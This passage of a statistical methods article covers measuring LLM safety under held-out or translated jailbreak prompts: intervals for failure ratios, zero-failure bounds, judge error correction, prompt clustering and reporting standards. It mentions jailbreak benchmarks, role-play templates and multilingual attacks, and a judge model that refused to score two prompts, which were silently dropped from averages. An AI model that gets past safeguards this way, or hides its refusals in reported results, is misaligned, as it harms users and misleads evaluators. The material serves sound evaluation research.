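In a constructed example with method A's rates, a model fails on 1 of 200 source prompts and 10 of 200 held-out prompts. R is 0.955 (interval 0.92 to 0.99), E is 10 (1.3 to 77), and the odds ratio is 10.5 (1.3 to 83). The same 400 responses give R to within a few percent, but the upper limit of E's interval is about 60 times the lower limit.

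Most of that range comes from the single source failure. Near the floor, 1/F is far larger than the other terms, so the precision of E and the odds ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures, and adding prompts helps only if it produces more of them. If the model had failed 1 and 10 times in sets of 20,000 prompts, the interval for E would still be 1.3 to 78.

### Better intervals for small counts

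These formulas may be unreliable when there is only one failure. If the true failure rates are 0.5 and 5 percent, 37 percent of repeated tests with 200 prompts per set will have no source failures, so F_S is zero and the formula for E gives no interval. *A New Confidence Interval for Odds Ratio* (2019) reports the same problem with the usual interval for odds ratios, which can also contain the true value less often than it should. In the other 63 percent of tests, by direct calculation, the interval for E contains the true value of 10 about 94 percent of the time. That is close to the target, but every interval that misses lies entirely below 10.

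A score interval is a better default. It contains every value of the ratio that is consistent with the observed counts, given how much the counts would vary if that value were true. *Compbdt*, a paper on diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 intervals for a ratio of two proportions, in which the best was an approximate score interval with 0.5 added to the counts. Score intervals also did well in the simulations of *Obtaining Valid Compatibility Intervals for Sequence Symmetry Analyses Utilizing Active Comparators*, where the Miettinen–Nurminen version contained the true value 95.1 percent of the time.

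In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend a Bayesian alternative for comparing two models on small test sets. Before the test, an evaluator chooses a prior, which is an assumption about which failure rates are plausible, and then updates it with the counts. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the updated distribution for each set is Beta(1 + F, 1 + N − F). The evaluator draws thousands of pairs of rates from the two distributions, calculates each pair's ratio and keeps the middle 95 percent of the ratios. Bowyer and colleagues do this for differences and odds ratios, and the same steps work for E.

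| Constructed example, 1 and 10 failures in 200 | 95 percent interval for E |
|---|---|
| Logarithm formula | 1.3 to 77 |
| Score interval | 1.7 to 60 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.6 to 47 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (adds 0.5 instead of 1) | 1.8 to 99 |
| Cautious interval based on how the 11 failures divide between the sets | 1.4 to 430 |

All five lower limits are above 1, so the failure rate almost certainly rose. The upper limits range from 47 to 430 because one source failure is compatible with a true source rate far below 0.5 percent.

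AI researchers have given more attention to intervals for a single rate. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a normal curve. For 1 failure in 200, it runs from −0.5 to 1.5 percent, although a rate cannot be negative, and for a perfect score it has no width. The Wilson interval, a type of score interval, runs from 0.09 to 2.8 percent for the same 1 failure in 200. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, textbook intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over all possible rates.

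Textbook confidence intervals are much less reliable near the ceiling than their average coverage suggests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated small evaluations with true pass rates from 2 to 98 percent. Textbook intervals contained the true rate 83 percent of the time overall but only 17 percent in the worst case, while Wilson intervals contained it 95 percent of the time overall and 91 percent at worst. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, did as badly as the textbook interval. If all 200 responses are refusals, every resample also consists of 200 refusals, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reached similar conclusions and suggested adding one or two artificial successes and as many artificial failures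 before resampling.

Arawjo's simulations cover rates and differences between rates, using at most 100 items and rates from 2 to 98 percent. They support Wilson intervals for refusal rates but do not show which interval is best for E when the source failure rate is 0.5 percent.

### More prompts do not make the scales agree

With 1,000 prompts per set, the interval for E is 4 to 25 for method A and 1.3 to 2.0 for method B, so B's lead on E is very unlikely to be due to chance. A's lead on R is much less certain. The intervals for R are 0.941 to 0.969 for A and 0.902 to 0.966 for B, and the difference in ln R is only 1.2 standard errors. Both teams used the same prompts, which could make the comparison a little more precise. But even if every prompt that defeated A also defeated B, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors, short of 1.96.

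If the rates stayed the same with 10,000 prompts per set, the intervals for R would be 0.950 to 0.959 for A and 0.923 to 0.943 for B. Those for E would be 7.5 to 13.4 and 1.5 to 1.7. The intervals for A and B would not overlap on either scale, and A would still lead on R and B on E. Sampling error shrinks as a test grows, but the disagreement between scales comes from the true rates. The larger test makes this disagreement clearer, because with 1,000 prompts an evaluator could still have dismissed A's lead on R as noise.

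### Zero failures

A model with a true failure rate of e refuses N independent prompts in a row with probability (1 − e)^N. The largest e that gives a perfect record at least 5 percent of the time is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 0 failures in 200 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, and after 0 in 1,000, about 0.3 percent. These are one-sided 95 percent limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval for 0 in 200 is 1.8 percent.

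The rule gives a limit, but E and the log-odds loss need an estimate above zero. The usual workaround is the half-count correction, which adds 0.5 to the failures and 0.5 to the refusals. A perfect record then has log-odds of

ln((N + 0.5) / 0.5) = ln(2N + 1)

This is 6.0 for 200 prompts and 7.6 for 1,000. Adding a half is a convention. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) mentions that some researchers add 1 instead, and *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* compares five corrections for a ratio of two rates. Adding 2 to each count is the Agresti–Coull method, a simplified form of the Wilson interval. In the constructed example below, the model refuses every source prompt and 95 percent of held-out prompts.

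| Added to each count | Source log-odds, N = 200 | Source log-odds, N = 1,000 | Log-odds loss, N = 200 | Log-odds loss, N = 1,000 | E, N = 200 | E, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 101 | 501 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 21 | 101 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 11 | 51 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6 | 26 |

The observed rates are the same in both test sizes, but the loss looks bigger in the larger one. This is partly reasonable, because a perfect record on 1,000 prompts is better evidence of a very low failure rate than one on 200. However, the estimate itself comes from the test size and the constant the evaluator chose. For example, adding 0.1 with 200 prompts gives the same loss as adding 0.5 with 1,000.

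The half-count correction can produce a false ranking when two methods are tested on different numbers of prompts. Suppose one method fails on none of 200 source prompts and 10 of 200 held-out prompts, and another fails on none of 1,000 and 40 of 1,000. With the correction, the log-odds losses are 3.1 and 4.4. The second method appears to lose more, although neither method has any source failures and the second has a lower held-out failure rate (4 percent instead of 5). If the tests are the same size, both methods get the same corrected source rate, so the held-out failures alone determine the ranking, whatever constant is added.

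When no failures are observed, the upper end of a Bayesian interval depends heavily on the prior. After 0 failures in 200, the interval for the log-odds of refusal is 4.0 to 9.0 under a uniform prior and 4.4 to 12.9 under the Jeffreys prior. With 10 held-out failures in 200, a uniform prior gives an interval for E of 2.5 to 430, while the score interval starts at about 2.6 and has no upper limit. An evaluator can therefore conclude that failures rose at least 2.5-fold, but any upper limit comes from the prior.

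### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a test without failures should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model, that its failure rate is some elevated value u, or that it is half of u. The probability of no failures in N independent prompts is (1 − u)^N under the first hypothesis and (1 − u/2)^N under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

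((1 − u) / (1 − u/2))^N

A result with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by this number. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and a u of 0.1 percent, the number is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then give the elevated rate a probability of about 44 percent. A single failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which would raise the probability from 50 to 61 percent.

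The next table converts Kaur's published 520-prompt results from bits to multiples of the odds. It also gives the probability of a clean result if the true rate is the elevated one.

| Elevated failure rate, u | Probability of zero failures | Odds multiplied by, after zero failures | Odds multiplied by, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
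| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Zero failures and one failure are equally informative when the elevated rate u is about 0.69/N, or 0.133 percent for 520 prompts. Below that rate, a clean result is weaker evidence than a single failure, and it quickly becomes almost uninformative as u falls. Kaur calls the clean result the stronger evidence above that rate, but once u exceeds about 0.27 percent, a single failure also favours the lower rate. At 1 percent, for example, the elevated hypothesis predicts about five failures, so one failure supports the lower rate, though less strongly than none.

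Kaur concludes that existing safety tests can support useful claims about common failures but not about rare ones. Halving the odds that a model has the elevated failure rate takes 138 prompts without a failure if that rate is 1 percent, and 13,862 if it is 0.01 percent. With a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds for rates below about 0.0014 percent. A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a longer test. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the elevated rate is 0.1 percent, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

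### Intervals for gain retention

Gain retention, G, divides the held-out gain from training, D_H, by the source gain, D_S. Either gain may be close to zero or negative, so an interval based on logarithms may not exist. Fieller's method tries each possible value g and asks whether D_H − g × D_S could be zero. It keeps every g for which

(D_H − g × D_S)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_H + g² × V_S − 2g × C)

V_H and V_S are the squared standard errors of the two gains, and C is their covariance, which is zero if the held-out and source prompts are independent. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* derives the interval this way and notes that it can be asymmetrical, unlike a simple plus-or-minus interval.

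The confidence interval for G can also be infinite. In the earlier constructed example, G was 160 percent. With 200 prompts for each measurement, source failures fall from 6 to 1 and held-out failures from 20 to 12. If the evaluator uses fresh prompts after training, the source gain is 1.92 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. Fieller's method then excludes only the values of G between about −6,700 percent and −61 percent.

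This odd-looking result follows from the data. A source gain of zero is still plausible, and as the denominator approaches zero, G grows without limit in one direction or the other, depending on the denominator's sign. *Ratios* (2007) gives the rule that Fieller's limits are finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise, according to *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, the result is either two separate infinite pieces, as here, or the whole number line. Researchers often prefer methods that always give a finite interval, but *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any such method can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

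With 1,000 prompts for each measurement, the interval is finite, at 61 to 344 percent. Reusing the same 200 prompts before and after training can also make it finite. If every prompt that still fails also failed before training, the interval is 45 to about 1,230 percent, which is too wide to show whether training worked better on source or held-out prompts.

### Shared templates and translations

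All the calculations so far assume independent prompts. Many safety test sets contain groups of related prompts, such as one role-play template applied to 20 different requests. If the template gets past the model's safeguards, the model will probably fail on most of the 20.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing maths problems from fewer templates. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about the same width, and their coverage fell from 99 to 51 percent.

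The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If method A's 1,000 prompts in each set came from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8. Each set would be equivalent to about 208 independent prompts, and the interval for E would widen from 4–25 to about 1.3–74. If 200 prompts come from 20 templates whose variants always succeed or fail together, zero failures in 200 is equivalent to zero in 20, and the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent.

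The right value of ρ varies greatly. Qiu found 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository, and suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on similar tests. Widening the intervals by the square root of the estimated design effect restored their coverage to 93–98 percent for the maths questions. This correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and coverage was only 76 percent in the most concentrated design. Jailbreak tests that count the best of many attempts may have the same problem.

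Another option is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single responses. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which ran repeated trials of the same games, its intervals were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the grouping. But it needs many groups, and Qiu found that its intervals were still too narrow with only 10 templates. For ratios, *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) adapts several standard intervals using the effective sample size and a matching number of successes.

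Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The share of prompts with a harmful response has an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The published counts are not enough to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

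Translation, as in Shukla and colleagues' test, creates pairs across the two sets, because each source prompt has a held-out counterpart. Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, since a request that is hard to refuse in English is probably hard in Kannada too. *Applying the compound Poisson process model* gives the general formula for the logarithm of a ratio whose two rates are correlated. For E, if B is the number of prompts that fail in both versions, it becomes

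SE of ln E = √(1/F_S + 1/F_H − 2B / (F_S × F_H))

Suppose that, for methods A and B, every item that fails in the source version also fails in the held-out version. Pairing then narrows B's interval for E from 1.3–2.0 to about 1.4–1.8, but A's only from 4–25 to about 4.4–23, because A has only five source failures.

Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test for checking whether the failure rate changed at all. The test uses only the prompts whose outcome differs between the two versions. If the one prompt that failed in the source version of the 200-prompt example also failed in translation, nine prompts changed from refusal to failure and none changed from failure to refusal, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. This result does not depend on whether the evaluator prefers R or E, because "no change" means the same thing on every scale. For estimating the size of the change in percentage points,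 Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data.

### Noise that looks like an interaction

Sampling error can also make methods appear to respond differently to a shift when they do not. Bhatti and Vaddina developed a check for this in large tables of models and attacks. They first fit a statistical model with no interaction, in which each model's general vulnerability and each attack's strength add up on the log-odds scale, as in the weakened-tendency model. They then simulate new tables from the fitted rates, with the same number of trials in each cell as the real data, and measure how much interaction appears by chance.

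On HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, interaction accounted for 0.185 of the variance in the real table and about 0.065 in the simulated ones, so most of it was real. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the widely quoted share is 0.2025, but simulated tables with no true interaction mostly had shares between 0.162 and 0.176. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore conclude that 84 percent of the quoted share is sampling noise. The quoted share is still above the simulated range, so some interaction probably remains. The check applies only to the log-odds scale.

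Counts of rank reversals, cases where one model is safer than another against most attacks but not all, have a similar problem. If the two models in each pair were equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks and faced 139 trials of each, chance alone would produce at least one reversal in 99 percent of pairs. In the real data, only 44 percent of pairs had one. A lower figure is expected because real models differ in overall safety, but since it does not exceed what chance alone could produce, counting reversals cannot show that different attacks work better on different models.

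### How many prompts are enough

Near the floor, it is better to plan a test around the expected number of failures than around the number of prompts. With 16 failures in each set, the standard error of ln E is about √(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.35, so the 95 percent interval extends from half the estimate to twice it.

| True failure rate | Prompts for 16 expected failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 160 |
| 5% | 320 |
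| 1% | 1,600 |
| 0.5% | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 |

An evaluator of method A would need 3,200 source prompts but only 320 held-out ones. The number of failures will vary around 16, and about one test in 23 will have fewer than 10. These sample sizes are for independent prompts, so a set with a design effect of 4.8 would have to be nearly five times as large.

Sixteen failures are enough to estimate E to within a factor of two, but not to detect a modest difference between models. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent. At failure rates of 0.1 percent or less, adding prompts may not be enough, because a judge that mislabels one refusal in a thousand would produce as many false failures as real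 ones.

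## Judge errors and very low attack success rates

A larger test reduces sampling error, but it does not correct a judge that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful, and specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a model's true failure rate is e, then on average

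measured failure rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

The measured attack success rate (ASR) includes both the real failures that the judge catches and its false alarms. If a model never fails, only the false alarms remain, so a judge with a specificity of 99 percent gives it an ASR of about 1 percent, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

### What the floor does to each measure

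In a constructed example, a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. A model truly fails on 0.2 percent of source prompts and 2 percent of held-out prompts. With this judge, the measured rates are 1.18 and 2.78 percent. The true failure ratio E is 10, but the measured ratio is 2.4. The true log-odds loss is 2.32, but the measured loss is 0.87. About 85 percent of the responses that the judge flags on the source set are harmless.

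The other two measures hardly change. The loss in percentage points goes from 1.8 to 1.6, and R from 0.982 to 0.984. Subtracting one measured rate from the other shows why the loss in points is so stable:

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting one measured rate from another cancels the false-alarm floor and shrinks the true difference by a constant factor, here 0.89. If the judge is equally accurate for every method and prompt set, it cannot change which method lost more percentage points, apart from sampling error. It can still change which does better on E. Suppose a weaker model's true failure rate rises from 10 to 40 percent. The weaker model does better on E when true rates are used (4 compared with 10) but worse when measured rates are used (3.7 compared with 2.4).

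The floor can also hide an undefined ratio. If the first model never failed on source prompts, its true E would be undefined, but its measured E would be an ordinary-looking 2.8.

### When the judge is less accurate on the held-out set

The discussion so far assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both sets. Its accuracy may differ if the held-out prompts are in another language or elicit a kind of response that the judge rarely classifies. In the constructed examples below, the judge always has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity on the source set.

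| True failure, source to held-out | Held-out sensitivity | Held-out specificity | Measured failure, source to held-out | True E | Measured E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 2% | 90% | 99% | 1.18% to 2.78% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1% to 1% | 90% | 96% | 1.89% to 4.86% | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1% to 2% | 45% | 99% | 1.89% to 1.88% | 2 | 1.0 |

In the second row, extra false alarms produce an apparent loss where there was none. In the third row, the model's failures double, but the judge misses so many of them that the measured rate stays the same. Using percentage points doesn't prevent either error, because the two floors differ in the second row and the two sensitivities differ in the third.

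Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same formula and use it to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give them different ASRs when their true success rates are equal. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each system, and the judge classifies 80 percent of the responses from each correctly, but the expected ASRs are 46 and 60 percent. These figures imply that the judge flags 76 percent of harmful responses and 16 percent of harmless ones from the first system, and 90 and 30 percent from the second.

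They cite earlier studies as evidence that real judges behave this way. One found that two different judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Another found that hallucinated responses caused false positives in commonly used judges. Attacks that append nonsense strings to a prompt may produce more such responses, so part of their apparent success could be judge error.

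How often a judge disagrees with human annotators also varies by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages and had people check the judge's labels. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. These figures do not separate false alarms from missed failures, but the most common source of disagreement was responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, which the judge often accepted. For instance, when a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of hair that belonged to a named man, the model explained what the test needs and advised consulting a professional. The judge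 accepted this answer, but the annotator did not. Such errors lower sensitivity, so they would tend to hide a loss.

The human labels aren't perfect either. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with average agreement of about 93 percent between its main judge and people across ten languages. That may be good enough to compare ASRs of 20 and 40 percent, but it is weak evidence that an ASR of 1 percent is accurate, because at that rate a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99 percent of the time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several multilingual studies that provide even less, pooling their reliability figures over all languages, which could hide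 a judge that works well only in English.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

e = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of responses with trusted labels. In the first example above, the corrected source rate is (0.0118 − 0.01) / 0.89, which recovers the true 0.2 percent.

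The correction works by subtracting the floor from the measured rate, and near the floor those two numbers are almost equal. If the judge is equally accurate on both sets, the corrected failure ratio is

E = (measured held-out rate − f) / (measured source rate − f)

where f is the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity. Sensitivity cancels, so everything depends on f. The next table keeps the measured rates at 1.18 and 2.78 percent and varies the evaluator's estimate of f by a tenth of a point at a time.

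| Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected source failure | Corrected held-out failure | Corrected E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.31% | 2.11% | 6.8 |
| 1.0% | 0.20% | 2.00% | 10 |
| 1.1% | 0.09% | 1.89% | 22 |
| 1.2% | −0.02% | 1.78% | none |

Estimating the judge's false-alarm rate f to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 38,000 labelled safe responses. If the judge wrongly flags two out of 200 such responses, the Wilson interval for f is 0.3 to 3.6 percent, which includes both measured attack success rates.

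The same problem occurs in medicine. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, had a positive rapid HIV test. Corrected for test errors, the prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Recalculating the terms of the standard error shows that about four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 people without HIV.

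Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's labels of recommended items, and three of four rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the correction gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which is reasonable for a single rate, but E is undefined when the source rate is zero.

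The correction also assumes that the error rates from the calibration set apply to the responses being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, provide data that show how badly this assumption can fail near the floor. They gave four models harmful requests with parts translated into Chinese or Spanish, and people checked 185 of the responses. The main judge had flagged 14 of the 15 that people considered unsafe and 6 of the other 170, a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent.

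One of the four models, GPT-5.4-mini, almost never gave unsafe help. The judge flagged 5 of its 2,691 responses, or 0.19 percent. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the human check gives a failure rate of −3.7 percent. A false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent would have produced about 95 flags even if every response had been safe, so the judge must make far fewer false alarms on this model than on the four models together. A second judge flagged 19 of the model's responses, only one of which the first judge had also flagged. With so little overlap, the flags are poor evidence of which responses were real failures, and Zhou and colleagues advise against ranking the model's unsafe rate against the others.

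### When the judge refuses to judge

A judge can also fail by giving no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. One of the tests has six safety prompts, and a Claude model scores each response from 1 to 10. On two of the prompts, the judge refused to give a score, whatever the response said. The software interface returned these refusals as normal replies, not errors, and the scoring program left them out of the average. The average therefore covered only four prompts in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test, and none of those reports mentioned it.

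The same two items were missing for every model, so all models were still compared on the same items. This would not hold if the judge's refusals depended on the response. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the judge declines to score the 10 most explicit failures. The measured ASR is then 10 in 990, about half the true rate. If this happened only on source prompts, where the judge detected the harm more easily, E would be about twice its true value.

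In a separate test, Menezes and colleagues used a simple rule to detect refusals in responses to 218 held-out harmful prompts. The rule, which missed refusals with unexpected wording, counted 6 responses (2.8 percent) as non-refusals. A manual check found that four of these were refusals and only one (0.46 percent of all responses) was a real safety failure. The correction would raise the refusal rate by about two percentage points at most, so R would barely change, but a failure ratio based on harmful help would fall to a sixth of its value. If the source failure rate were 1 percent, the failure ratio would fall from 2.8 to 0.46, turning an apparent loss into a gain. The manual check covered only the six apparent non-refusals, so it would have missed any response among the other 212 that began with a refusal and then helped anyway.

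### Responses that are neither refusals nor harmful help

The calculations so far have counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, but many responses are neither refusals nor successful attacks. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, a user asks in Kannada how to write a convincing phishing email. Instead of refusing or helping, the model replies that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that the state of Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood.

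In the table, "neither" is the size of this third group, calculated by subtracting the average refusal and attack success rates from 100 percent. The group's actual share would be larger if some responses received both labels. The last three columns use English as the source set.

| Language | Refusal | Attack success | Neither | R | Ratio of non-refusals | Ratio of ASRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
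| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% | – | – | – |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 1.11 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% | 1.04 | 0.98 | 2.21 |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% | 0.76 | 1.15 | 2.17 |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% | 0.56 | 1.29 | 4.68 |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% | 0.54 | 1.29 | 4.49 |

For Kannada, E is 1.3 if every non-refusal counts as a failure and 4.5 if only harmful responses do. In Marathi, the models refused slightly more often than in English, yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often. R and the ratio of ASRs conflict because they measure different events. If refusal and attack success were complements, any rise in one would be an equal fall in the other. A change of scale cannot produce the conflict either, because an increasing function never turns a gain into a loss.

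Shukla and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to evasive or off-topic replies and to external filters that block a harmful response after the model has written it. They treat it as a safety breakdown specific to the Indian languages and describe the unclassified share in English as much smaller, but in their own averages the English share is 56.0 percent, higher than in Hindi or Marathi. They also say that most of the unclassified English responses are legitimate refusals or neutral responses. If many of them are refusals, the judge should have counted them as such, and the English refusal rate in the denominator of R is too low.

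The opposite disagreement is also possible. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to imitate the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in ten languages. They classified the models' responses as safe, unsafe or invalid. For a Llama model, the unsafe share rose from 12.5 to 13.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. The safe share fell significantly, mostly because more responses were invalid. A ratio of safe shares would therefore show a loss of safety, while a ratio of ASRs would show almost none.

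Invalid responses are more likely in languages that a model handles badly. Vij and colleagues describe tests in which gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. When one Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, the response drifted into English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for edge cases. The judge in *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 languages, labels responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

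Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did not use judge-scored ASRs for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili because they considered them unreliable. Native speakers who read the outputs found repetition, copied prompts, corrupted Amharic script and, in Twi, stray Bible verses. The researchers instead calculated each model's probability of producing a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1 percent. They acknowledge that garbled output could also lower this number, so a low value is not clear evidence that safety training failed.

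An incoherent reply gives an attacker nothing useful, so it should not count as a failure when measuring present harm. But it is not evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful, and a later model with better Kannada might answer the phishing question properly. An ASR close to zero in a poorly supported language can therefore reflect a lack of ability more than successful safety training.

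Refusals are often easier to judge than harm. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, switching judges raised the unsafe rate for the same Gemini responses from 6.4 to 17.4 percent, while disagreements about refusals almost cancelled out, with 25 in one direction and 24 in the other. Judging refusals still requires a rule for empty responses. Zhou and colleagues treated them as missing; counting ten empty Gemini responses as non-refusals would have increased two of their main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points.

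An evaluator could also leave out the third group and calculate the harmful share of the remaining responses. In the data from Shukla and colleagues, that share is 11 percent in English and 50 percent in Kannada, assuming no response received both labels. But the remaining prompts differ between the two languages. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check, restricting their comparison to requests that Gemini could correctly restate. They treated it only as a secondary analysis because translation itself affects which requests a model understands.

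## How to design and report a comparison

A report on two safety-training methods should start with four counts for each: refusals and failures on the source set, and refusals and failures on the held-out set. Readers can calculate R, E, the log-odds loss and approximate intervals from these counts, but can't recover the counts from a ratio. If the judge labels some responses as neither refusals nor harmful help, the report should count those separately. Results for individual prompts are even more useful, because readers can see which failures share a template and which prompts fail in both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

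| Constructed example, with 95 percent intervals | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out refusals and failures | 950 and 50 | 840 and 160 |
| Held-out failure rate | 5.0% (3.8–6.5%) | 16.0% (13.9–18.4%) |
| Source refusals and failures | 995 and 5 | 900 and 100 |
| Source failure rate | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 10.0% (8.3–12.0%) |
| R | 0.955 (0.941–0.969) | 0.933 (0.902–0.966) |
| E | 10 (4–25) | 1.6 (1.3–2.0) |
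| Log-odds loss | 2.35 (1.43–3.27) | 0.54 (0.27–0.81) |

The held-out failure rates come first because they determine the expected harm. Out of 10,000 harmful requests like those in the held-out set, model A would help with about 500 and model B with about 1,600. The rates differ by 11 percentage points, with an interval of 8.4 to 13.7. A also fails less often on the source set, so it would help with fewer harmful requests than B for any mix of familiar and unfamiliar requests.

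The next step is to check whether the methods swap ranks between the sets. A and B do not, and both lose refusals, so which one lost more depends on the scale. The report should give the loss on at least two scales. R and E are a good pair because they are the extremes of the four measures, so if they rank the methods the same way, percentage points and log-odds will too.

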